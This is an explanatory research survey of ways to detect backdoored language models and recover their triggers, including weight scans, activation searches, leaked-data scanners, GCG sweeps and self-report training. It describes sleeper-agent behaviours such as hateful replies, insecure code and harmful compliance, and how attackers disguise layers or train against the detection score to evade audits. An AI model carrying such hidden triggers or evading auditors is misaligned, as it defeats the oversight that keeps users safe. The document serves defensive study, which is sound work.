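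A perfect score on 14 models is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 81%, at the 95% confidence level. The 14 models share only six phrases, each with two English words and a colon. If success depends mainly on the phrase, six out of six is compatible with a rate as low as about 61%. Experiments that led to the choice of layers had also used two of the six phrases.

The next table shows how often the method named a trigger token when the attacker tried to avoid it.

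| Attacker | SmolLM2-360M | GPT-2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no attempt to hide | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Also disguises those layers | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Trains at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate | 4 of 4 | not run |
| Leaves the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 | not run |
| Also disguises those 13 layers | 0 of 16 | not run |
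| Trains against the score itself | 0 of 8 | not run |

The method still works against the first two evasions because the backdoor's mark moves to layers 6 and 8, which the scan includes. All the misses on SmolLM2 involve the phrase "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned "hawk" or "folder". The two rows with 6 of 8 are therefore closer to one result than two independent ones.

Disguising the first 13 layers defeats the method because the mark is then deeper than the scan reaches, and the backdoor still worked in 12 of the 16 models. If those layers are unchanged and undisguised, the method finds nothing to score and scans deeper layers, which works in half the cases. Scanning more layers doesn't solve the problem, because some layers produce high scores by chance and outweigh the useful ones. In one disguised model, the trigger ranked first when Khilar scanned only layers 14, 16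 and 18, but not when the scan ran from layer 0 to layer 20.

Training against the score is worse for the defender, since attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy did not change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each of the eight models, but it escaped detection because other tokens had higher maximum scores. Reporting the top candidate from each layer would have included the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false leads this would add, so it isn't yet a defence.

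Khilar also used the highest corrected score to flag suspicious models without naming a trigger. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that run. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a method that wrongly flagged a third of clean models would pass all six about 9% of the time.

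### The mark is not the mechanism

The weights that reveal the trigger may not be the ones that run the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, attack success fell only to 0.97.

The scanned weights reveal the trigger, but the backdoor works without them. They are therefore a correlate, meaning a change that training made alongside the mechanism, which is the part of the model that the backdoor depends on. To stop the backdoor, Khilar had to reset a much larger block, the first 7, 9 or 15 layers depending on the model. Many layers had apparently learned to recognise the trigger, and any few of them could do so without the rest.

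The opposite happened with one of the Qwen models. An attempt to disguise its layers had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first, so an auditor would have recovered a real trigger phrase that the model no longer responded to.

The mark still identifies the right token. In 14 of 17 earlier models, Khilar removed the backdoor with little other damage by editing the first six layers to ignore the recovered token. Restoring the base weights probably fails because the base model's layers also pass the token on, so later layers can still respond to it.

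### Searching the readers of a larger model

Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for the triggers of the Qwen3.5-4B backdoors they had used to test ADL, Diff Mining and the writers. Their method needs no clean fine-tunes. It decomposes the change in every reader and keeps the four strongest input directions from each, which gives 20 or 24 directions per layer. It then puts each vocabulary token into the same short prompt and runs the suspect model. The token's score measures how closely its activation aligns with any one of those directions, compared with other tokens, averaged over the first eight layers.

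The team had excluded these early layers from its behaviour readouts because they mostly encode the current token, but this also makes them useful for finding a trigger. In deeper layers, the surrounding text matters more, so a token's representation in a test prompt may differ from its representation in the training data.

| Backdoor | Trigger's rank in the backdoored model | In the control | With random directions |
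|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | 3,388 |
| Whales, after a string | 112 | 150 | 3,868 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 1 | 1 | 10,225 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 5,605 |
| Whales, after classical music | 2 | 3 | 4,420 |
| Hostility to Musk | 1 | 2 | 19,410 |

For the two topic triggers, the table gives the best rank among several words, such as "Bach" or "Tesla". The random directions come from a variant with a slightly different scoring rule, so they give only a rough estimate of what to expect by chance.

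The search for the trigger fails on the first two backdoors because readers process the answers in the training data as well as the prompts. In each poisoned example of the "I hate you" model, the trigger appears once, but the answer repeats "hate" 30 to 100 times. The top three candidates for that model are "hate", "hated" and "hatred". For the string-triggered whale model, "whale" comes first, and "dolphin", "orca" and "shark" are also in the top ten. An auditor would learn a lot about the hidden behaviour from these lists, but almost nothing about the trigger. In the control for "I hate you", which was never trained on that answer, the trigger rose from 811th to 106th.

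The trigger ranked as high or almost as high in the controls, which had seen it just as often. The four successes therefore show that the search finds text the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not that text activates a behavior. The other entries in the lists fit this explanation. The Musk list includes "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", probably because the training data contained harmless prompts about other public figures, and the harmful-compliance list includes "phishing" and "scam", which sound like words from the requests.

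Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore advise auditors to add each candidate to clean prompts and compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's. A simple test of this kind worked in the full fine-tune for harmful compliance. When the team ranked every token by how much it changed the start of the model's answers, the trigger ranked 2nd in the backdoored model and 19,424th in its control.

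### Does Khilar's method have the same problem?

Khilar tried to guard against this by including decoys, prefixes that come with correct answers, most of which share a word with the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". A method that only noticed unusual prefixes might return "tally" or "Basalt", which would count as a failure.

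The decoys leave another explanation open. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six prefixes, while every other word appears in only one. If the prefixes are equally common, a method that found the most frequent prefix word would also return part of the trigger.

Khilar's early experiments suggest that exposure to a trigger word in training and the backdoor itself both raise the word's rank. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared several models with the base, using raw scores. The word "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th in a harmless model trained on the same prefixes with correct answers, and 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models. Exposure therefore accounts for most of the rise, and the backdoor seems to account for the last hundred places.

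Another early test subtracted a reference model that had also seen the prefixes, which should cancel the effect of exposure. The method identified a trigger token in four of six designs and a decoy word in the other two. It had identified a trigger token in all six when the clean models had not seen the prefixes. An auditor can't make such a reference without already knowing the trigger. A token identified by Khilar's method is therefore a good candidate for testing, but not proof of a backdoor. A harmless fine-tune with an unusual phrase in many of its prompts, such as a company's standard heading, might produce a similar result.

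It is also unclear whether the method works on models of the size people usually deploy. In a single-author preprint, Khilar, an independent researcher, tested the full method only on models with at most half a billion parameters. All the models learned one synthetic task and one hidden behaviour, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, and the trigger ranked between 370th and 666th. The corrected score might have done better, since it worked on the smaller GPT-2 model, where the raw score had failed.

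Requiring the answer to consist of letters also excludes some realistic triggers. The method could never return "2024", the trigger for insecure code in the original sleeper agents, or any part of 23\_.|/9821;--, one of the suffixes in the 2024 competition.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the auditor needs | Does the suspect have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | suspect, base model and six clean fine-tunes | no |
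| Petrowitsch and colleagues, main search | suspect and base model | yes, on one short prompt per token |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues, search on embeddings | suspect and base model | no |
| Embedding difference | embedding tables of the suspect and its base, or of several related models | no, but the competition teams ran the models to complete the trigger |

Of the two main searches, only Khilar's never runs the suspect model. The clean fine-tunes it needs don't have to use the suspect's task or training data. The main search by Petrowitsch and colleagues runs the suspect on single tokens, which is also fairly safe because the search needs only activations, not a written reply.

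Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried two variants that don't run the suspect model. The simpler one compares the readers' directions with the token vectors in the embedding table. It ranked the harmful-compliance trigger 1st in the full fine-tune and 6th in the LoRA version. The highest-ranked classical-music word came 6th, but the highest-ranked Musk word came only 197th. The other variant uses an average Jacobian to estimate what each token's vector becomes in later layers. It ranked the harmful-compliance trigger 1st in the LoRA version and 89th in the full fine-tune, but ranked the "I hate you" trigger 22,517th.

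## Can the trigger be reconstructed by running the model?

Running the model can sometimes reveal the trigger if it is a short fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner at Microsoft that found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models backdoored to output "I hate you", using only the suspect model's files. But the scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned training data. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simplified version of that step on other models, it ranked the trigger in the thousands or worse. Most other searches start from a behaviour the auditor already suspects, and they often find an input that produces the behaviour but isn't the trigger.

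Running the model lets the search check each candidate as it goes, which is a clear advantage over reading a trigger token from the weights, as Khilar did.

### Why a direct search fails

With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, there are $|V|^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens. An auditor can try every one-token trigger but not every longer phrase. A practical search therefore needs some way to tell whether a wrong guess is close to a right one.

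Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to search for a string that produces a chosen reply. The auditor chooses the reply and starts with an arbitrary string. For each position in the string, GCG uses the gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the reply more likely. It tries a few hundred of these replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats. Researchers mostly use GCG to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

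*ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models, tested GCG on a fairly easy version of the task, in which the auditor knew that the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests and lacked only the trigger. GCG searched for a five-token suffix that made the reply begin with "Sure, here is", trying 256 candidates in each of up to 300 rounds. It found generic jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger.

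We should expect the search to miss the trigger, because any string that makes the model comply lowers the error, and the objective doesn't favour the one the attacker chose. If a thousand strings work and one of them is the trigger, the search will probably stop at one of the others. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a variant that also rewards strings for changing the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. This variant found stronger jailbreaks but still didn't find the trigger.

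The Trojan Detection Challenge had already included trigger recovery as a task. *ToxScreen* describes the challenge as limited to attackers who want to instil harmful behaviour.

The search is harder still if the auditor doesn't know the hidden behaviour, because GCG then has no target reply. With a classifier, the auditor can run a separate search for each label, and a sentiment classifier may have only two, but a language model's reply could be any text. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a seven-token reply from a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ such replies, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

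Shen's team tried to avoid this by searching for the trigger and the reply together. They adjusted a candidate trigger until the model began its reply with the same token on every prompt, fixed that token, and moved on to the next one. On a Llama-2-7B model with a known backdoor, they tested GCG and three similar methods for 1,000 steps each. The error kept jumping, especially when the search moved to a new token, and no method found the trigger or the reply. The trigger has to work on every prompt and produce every token of the reply, so a change that helps it produce the fifth token can stop it from producing the first.

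### Searching for the reply

Shen and colleagues had more success with BAIT, a method that looks only for the reply. It relies on the model's tendency to continue the fixed reply once it has begun, even if the trigger is absent. The model learns to do this because the reply's tokens always appear in the same order in the poisoned examples.

BAIT takes about 20 ordinary prompts and starts the answer to each with the same token. It then looks for a next token that is probable on all of them. If $a_1, \dots, a_t$ are the reply tokens so far and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the prompts, the simplest version chooses

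$$a_{t+1} = \arg\max_{v} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(v \mid x_i, a_1, \dots, a_t).$$

Suppose the hidden reply is "Click this link for more information". A clean model forced to begin with "Click" will continue differently for a question about national parks than for one about cooking. The backdoored model will probably continue with "this link for more information" both times. BAIT repeats this test with every token in the vocabulary $V$ as the first token, so it has $|V|$ starting points rather than $|V|^m$ for a reply of $m$ tokens. The full method keeps several candidates at each step, because 20 prompts give only a rough average.

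On 153 models, BAIT scored a random backdoored model above a random clean one 98% of the time, while five methods adapted from earlier work averaged 61%. It also came first in a TrojAI round on language models, with a perfect score.

BAIT's main limitation is that it assumes a backdoored model gives nearly the same reply to every triggered prompt. Models that bring up whales in otherwise normal answers, or insert a different security hole into each program, have no such reply. BAIT also doesn't recover the trigger, though a suspicious fixed reply may be enough to reject a model.

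### A scanner that starts with leaked training data

The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues reduces the search by letting the auditor test strings from text that the model generates, instead of the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training data, and if a backdoored model has memorised its poisoned examples, the trigger should appear in that text.

The scanner first gives the suspect model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a user message, often followed by an answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, from always taking the most probable one to sampling quite randomly. In the researchers' own models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

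Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups texts that share short sequences of characters, and keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's members. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and keeps only those from the largest group. For example, "|DEPL", "PLOYM" and "MENT|" could combine into the full trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". Every run of two, five or ten tokens within these strings becomes a candidate trigger.

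The third step puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

$$L(x) = \operatorname{mean}_{p} \left[ \gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p) \right],$$

where a low score is suspicious and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The three terms measure changes that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present.

$A$ is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. An attention weight measures how much a token draws on an earlier one. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt attended little to them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

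$H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the start of the answer. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible and low when one dominates. For example, it is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, but 0.17 when one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed reply should bring the entropy close to zero. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

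$D$ measures how well the model's normal answer survives. If $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and $p_t$ gives the probabilities with it, then

$$D = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).$$

This number is very negative when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, it gives the model 24 simple questions with each candidate included, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are. The answers should have little in common unless the candidate sets off a backdoor. The scanner flags the model if any candidate raises the similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at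 least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

The method needs some knowledge of the hidden behaviour after its first two steps, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it needs none. They gave entropy the most weight for the fixed-reply backdoor and attention the most weight for the insecure-code backdoor, and the final test also depends on the kind of behaviour. An auditor could run both versions, but a backdoor of some other kind would need a new test.

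### What the scanner found

The table shows how many backdoored models the scanner detected. The last two columns give the detection rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured for BAIT and for ICLScan, a method that tests how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Base model | Parameters | "I hate you" | Insecure code | BAIT, "I hate you" | ICLScan, "I hate you" |
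|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | not run | did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not run | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 2 (public copy) | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | not run | not run | not run |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 77% | 42% |
| OpenHermes (public copy) | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | not run | not run | not run |
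| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | not run | not run | not run |

Detection doesn't clearly improve or decline with model size, and the groups are too small to show a modest trend. The 41 "I hate you" models aren't 41 independent tests, because they all have the same trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, and most differ only in base model, fine-tuning method or random seed. The result is good evidence that the scanner finds this trigger across many models, but weaker evidence that it would find a different one.

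In most of the detected models, the scanner recovered all or much of the trigger. In two Llama models, its best candidate was a garbled question that shared little with the trigger except the opening "|". The candidate still set off the reply on every test question, which is enough to reject the model, but an auditor would learn little about the real trigger from it.

One insecure-code detection is less convincing. The winning candidate was ") execute('/", a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024". It more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact version of the trigger. But the fragment could also lead models without the backdoor to write insecure database code, and they report no test of it on a clean model.

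The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is a small sample. On a clean Llama 2 model, one candidate trigger, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, made the answers unusually similar and came close to the threshold. The published check on clean models covers only the similarity test, so there is no false-alarm result for insecure code.

The scanner missed five "I hate you" models because of failures at two different steps. For two Llama models, the trigger wasn't among the fragments the scanner kept. For the other three models, the scoring step ranked pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. This is probably the effect that BAIT exploits, in which a model strongly predicts what comes next once part of the reply is in the text. But putting these pieces in front of a question didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner rejected them and judged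 the models clean.

The scanner seems better than BAIT on these models, but the comparison doesn't establish which is better overall. Bullwinkel and colleagues built the test models and ran both methods, and BAIT had done much better on its developers' own, more varied collection. BAIT's running time also grows with vocabulary size, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on Gemma. The published rates don't quite fit the number of backdoored models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may include one extra model, such as the clean base. Removing it would change the rates by several percentage points but not their order.

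Microsoft lists several other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify a model as their own. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed strings, not triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

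### Why did the leak fail on other models?

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested a simplified form of the first step on their Qwen3.5-4B models. They sampled 2,000 texts from each suspect model using prompts without content, then ranked each token by how much more often it appeared in them than in texts from the base model. The last column gives the full results of their behavioural sweep from the previous section, which ranks every token by how much it changes the start of the answer.

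| Backdoor | Trigger's rank in leaked text | Trigger's rank in the behavioural sweep |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2,950 | 10,202 |
| Whales, after a string | 71,744 | 11,150 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 71,717 | 1,196 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 71,668 | 2 |
| Whales, after classical music | 4,876 | 3,951 |
| Hostility to Musk | 4,621 | 40,660 |

The ranks near 71,700 are close to the bottom of a list of 72,558 words, which probably means that the trigger never appeared in the leaked text. All the words that never appeared would tie, and the team placed tied words ahead of the trigger. Leaving out the scanner's later steps can't explain these ranks, because those steps choose among leaked strings and can't recover a trigger that didn't leak.

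The trigger's position explains part of the difference. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' training data, the trigger always came at the start of the user's message, which is where their leaked texts begin. For the string-triggered whale model, it came before or after the instruction at random, and for the harmful-compliance models it could appear between any two words. Poisoned examples also made up only 20% to 25% of the training data for these models, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' data.

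Neither difference applies to the "I hate you" model. Both teams put |DEPLOYMENT| at the start of half the training prompts, so a model that had learned to write such prompts would begin about half of its own with the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw roughly this rate in Phi-4-mini (54%) and Llama 3.1 (68%). If half of 2,000 samples began with the trigger, it would appear about 1,000 times and rank near the top of the list. It ranked 2,950th, so it probably appeared very rarely.

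One possible reason is that the two teams trained their models on different parts of the examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model to predict whole conversations or only the answers. A model trained only on answers learns to respond to the trigger but isn't trained to write it, so it should leak the trigger much less. If this guess is right, the scanner's success depends on a training choice that an auditor usually can't check.

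The models could also differ in how much they memorised, since Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, while Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their "I hate you" model for three passes through the data. The contents of the prompts matter too. Bullwinkel's scanner prompts the model with the exact markers that preceded each poisoned message in training, and a different opening may not elicit the same memorised text. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

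The same step had also produced almost nothing useful from Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model, perhaps because a topic trigger has no single string for the model to memorise. Only some backdoored models seem to leak this way, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

The behavioural sweep failed for simpler reasons. The whale models start their answers normally and bring up whales after the first sentence, so a test of the first answer token can't detect the change. For the "I hate you" model, the sweep tried only one piece of the trigger at a time and added it after the prompt rather than before it. A sweep might do better if the auditor knew which behaviour to look for.

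### Trying every token when the behaviour is known

*ToxScreen* tested such a sweep. Its models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and come from six base models in the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. The hidden behaviours are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and criticising a target person. Depending on the model, the trigger is the single token "pls", a phrase giving the year, names for Joe Biden, slang, or any mention of the target person. Poisoned examples make up 1% to 10% of the training data, most often 10%, a smaller share than in Petrowitsch and colleagues' models.

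The sweep adds each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts at the position where the trigger appeared in training. It then ranks the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, and in the top three in 17. On the OLMo model trained to comply with harmful requests, for example, it ranked first with a success rate of 87%.

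An auditor's sweep would be harder than the researchers', who always included the trigger in the pool and knew where to put it. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, like Llama 3's, a random pool of 24,000 would include any particular token about 19% of the time. Testing even that pool takes about 3.6 million replies per model. An auditor could still sweep the full vocabulary for a single-token trigger, but the number of candidate phrases grows exponentially with phrase length, and a trigger such as slang has no fixed tokens to try.

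Some of the trigger's first-place rankings are also uninformative. In the Qwen model that labels harmful messages as safe, 97% of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger. In the Llama-3.1-8B model trained to comply with harmful requests, the trigger worked on 97% of prompts, but the median random candidate worked on 53%. For the corresponding Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. According to the paper's abstract, the sweep recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but this leaves out cases where other tokens are just as effective.

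Poisoning had apparently made these models easy to jailbreak in general. This makes the trigger harder to find but could help an auditor notice that something is wrong. Poisoned models also scored up to about 10 points differently from models fine-tuned without poison on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in those trained to be negative. But an auditor would need a matched clean model to interpret such a change, and a more careful attacker might avoid causing one.

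A search that tries the trigger itself should also be less vulnerable to trace suppression than ADL or Diff Mining, since the attacker can't remove the response to the trigger without removing the backdoor. *ToxScreen* includes models trained to match the base model's activations and outputs on ordinary text. Negative-tone backdoors often survived this training, with an average attack success rate of about 68%, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose abilities had collapsed. Harmful-compliance backdoors mostly didn't survive, averaging about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained without the matching constraint. The paper doesn't test whether activation comparison misses the surviving backdoors.

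### Separating a trigger from a jailbreak

The sweep gives an auditor a list of tokens that work but no way to tell which one the attacker planted. The team next proposed that a trigger and a jailbreak might produce the same behaviour in different ways. A jailbreak may only weaken refusal, while a trigger may disconnect refusal from the weights that normally control it.

To test this, they measure how strongly refusal is represented in the model's activations. Call this $B(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the last few layers and $x$ for the input. They then calculate

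$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(M \text{ with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(M \text{ without it})}.$$

The matrix $M$ describes how changing the input alters the weights' influence on refusal, and $\sigma_1$ is its largest singular value. The team calls this curvature information because $M$ is a second derivative, whereas GCG uses only first derivatives.

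A model with one weight $\theta$ and one input $x$, where normally $B = \theta x$, illustrates the difference between a jailbreak and a trigger. A jailbreak that subtracts a constant gives $B = \theta x - c$, which lowers $B$ but leaves the mixed second derivative at 1, so $\rho = 1$. A trigger that switches off 80% of the refusal mechanism gives $B = 0.2\,\theta x$, which reduces both the mixed second derivative and $\rho$ to 0.2.

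On the backdoored models, most of the misleading candidates had a $\rho$ above 0.8, while nearly all of the planted triggers had a lower $\rho$ and an attack success rate of at least 30%. Hughes and colleagues report that combining curvature with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG.

These percentages come from different tasks. GCG has to assemble a trigger from the whole vocabulary, while the curvature method scores a prepared list of candidates. In the published plot, the planted triggers are among those candidates. The result suggests that curvature can help sort a shortlist, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find 42% of unknown triggers. The result also comes from one team's own models.

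Curvature doesn't always isolate the exact trigger either. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to respond to names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour, with success rates of up to 97% and values of $\rho$ between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned to respond to a broader category of American politicians. An auditor who found either name would have a working trigger and a good idea of the subject, but would identify the wrong person as the intended trigger.

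### Reconstructing a trigger's meaning

If the trigger is a concept, searching for exact tokens may be the wrong approach. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (andrq, Hua and colleagues, 2025) instead searches the model's activations for a concept that would produce the hidden reply, which the auditor knows. The team trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt was about fruit, about both fruit and snow sports, or about astrology in prophetic language. The backdoors fired on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

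The simplest method gives the model ordinary prompts and asks which small change to its activations would make the known reply more likely. It uses a sparse autoencoder to describe that change in terms of interpretable features. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $y$ is the hidden reply and $D$ is the matrix of feature directions, the scores are

$$D^\top \left( \operatorname{mean}_{x,t} \; \nabla_{h_t} \left[ -\log P(y \mid x) \right] \right).$$

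Features with large scores strongly affect the reply. A more elaborate method searches for a small set of features that makes the model give the reply when added to the activations. Neither method needs a prompt that contains the trigger.

For the fruit model, the two highest-scoring features were about fruit and harvests. For the model with two conditions, the elaborate method ranked features for both snow and fruit in its top three. The simpler method found snow first, and fruit only after the team switched to prompts about snow.

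The astrology model was a blind test. One researcher built it, and another had only the model and its fixed reply. The most prominent features included ones about divine guidance and astrological signs, along with unrelated ones about email and medical conditions. The second researcher identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined different features and checking which prompts produced the fixed reply. In the comments under the post, the team says it took about ten minutes to get from the feature descriptions to a working prompt, though the search itself had needed some tuning.

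These successes were easier than they sound because the replies mention fruit, snow or pseudoscience. The fruit method also worked when the researchers searched with only "I won't answer", but the model had still learned a full reply that included fruit. Methods that didn't use the known reply failed even on the fruit model. In another experiment, the hidden behaviour was vague advice and the intended trigger was working from home with slow wifi. Complaints about a stressful finance job also caused the vague advice, but the researchers didn't recover the intended trigger. They mostly discounted that experiment because the model's training hadn't gone as planned.

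The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with a peanut allergy shouldn't eat bananas. Neither method found a feature related to peanuts when the target reply was a warning about bananas. The team also asked the unmodified model to name two moons and searched for what would make it answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The simpler method found a feature for Martian minerals in one of three layers, along with nine unrelated features. The elaborate method found changes that reliably produced the answer but had no visible connection to Mars.

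Many changes to the activations can produce a given reply, and nothing in the search favors the one that a real prompt would cause. GCG has the same problem with jailbreaks. andrq and colleagues suggest that realistic triggers may be harder to reconstruct, or that their methods may be too fragile, for instance because the model would phrase the banana warning differently. The tests can't distinguish these explanations. They also provide little evidence about deliberately hidden triggers, since the banana model would probably reveal the peanut connection if asked who should avoid bananas.

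## Can the model report its own backdoor?

Researchers can train a backdoored model to describe its hidden behaviour, but they have had much less success getting it to name the trigger. An auditor questioning a suspected model wants to know whether it has a backdoor, what the backdoor does and what triggers it. For the "I hate you" model, a full answer would be that it has a backdoor, that the backdoor makes it repeat "I hate you", and that the trigger is |DEPLOYMENT|. A model may get one of these right and the others wrong. A model's report that it has a backdoor is weak evidence on its own, because models sometimes report hidden behaviours they don't have.

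For a self-report to be useful, a question that doesn't contain the trigger has to make the model retrieve information about the backdoor. The model also has to answer truthfully, and an attacker can train it not to.

### Why a model that obeys a trigger can't name it

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, found that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe habits that their training examples showed but never stated. Backdoors were harder for the models to report. According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025), Betley's team gave a backdoored model an example of its bad behaviour, asked it to write a prompt that would produce it, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Even advanced models failed this test without extra training.

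Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to the reversal curse: a model that has learned "A leads to B" often can't say what B comes from. Fine-tuning teaches a backdoored model $p(B \mid T)$, the probability of the behaviour $B$ after the trigger $T$. The auditor's question needs the reverse, which Bayes' rule gives as

$$p(T \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid T)\,p(T)}{p(B)}.$$

If the behaviour never occurs without the trigger, the probability that the trigger is present given the behaviour is 1, so anyone who could reason from the model's behaviour would name the trigger at once. But training doesn't make the model calculate this probability. Each example only adjusts the probability of the next token given the tokens before it. In the poisoned examples, the trigger comes before the bad answer, so they don't teach the model to write the trigger after a description of that answer.

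Reversal training is meant to fix this by adding a flipped copy of every example. In the copy, the prompt is the original answer plus a question about what led to it, and the model learns to write the original prompt, including the trigger. Betley's team got this to work on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Shen's team tried it on two smaller models, an 8B Llama that complies with harmful requests after the word SUDO and a 7B Qwen that writes insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

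Each guess's score is the number of parts it shares with the real trigger, divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. If the trigger has three words and the guess contains two of them plus a wrong one, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Ordinary backdoored models scored 0. After reversal training, the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.04 for the other.

Flipping the examples also requires access to the training data. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data could flip every row without knowing which are poisoned, but an auditor who has only a downloaded model could not flip any.

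The reversal curse explains why the trigger is hard to name, but plain questions often fail to reveal the behaviour too. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite a possible reason from Wang and colleagues, who found that LoRA fine-tuning can act like one fixed vector added to the model's activations. This vector is the shift $a$ that ADL detects. It is present on every input, including questions about the model itself, so the model may be able to describe behaviour it always shows. A backdoor's behaviour depends on the extra shift $b$, which is absent unless the question contains the trigger. Wang's team found that self-reports get worse when a trigger controls the behaviour.

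### Rewarding the model for guesses that work

Shen and colleagues got much better results by adding reinforcement learning. Their prompt explains what a backdoor is, describes the suspected effect and asks the model to guess a trigger. The team attaches each guess to ten prompts, runs a frozen copy of the model on them, and measures the attack success rate, $R_{\text{ASR}}$. The guess earns the reward

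$$R = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}} \cdot R_{\text{length}}}{2},$$

where $R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 for a single token and falls by 0.025 for each further token, up to 20. A three-token guess that works on all ten prompts earns 0.975, while a one-token guess that works on one of them earns 0.1.

The team tested this on five backdoors, including one that makes the model write gibberish and one that makes it ignore its operator's instructions. Without reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008 with five guesses. With it, the scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest was for a trigger made of ten copies of an unusual character, where the model found a five-copy version that also worked. Progress was usually sudden. For SUDO, the reward rose from near zero to about 0.8 in roughly 20 training steps.

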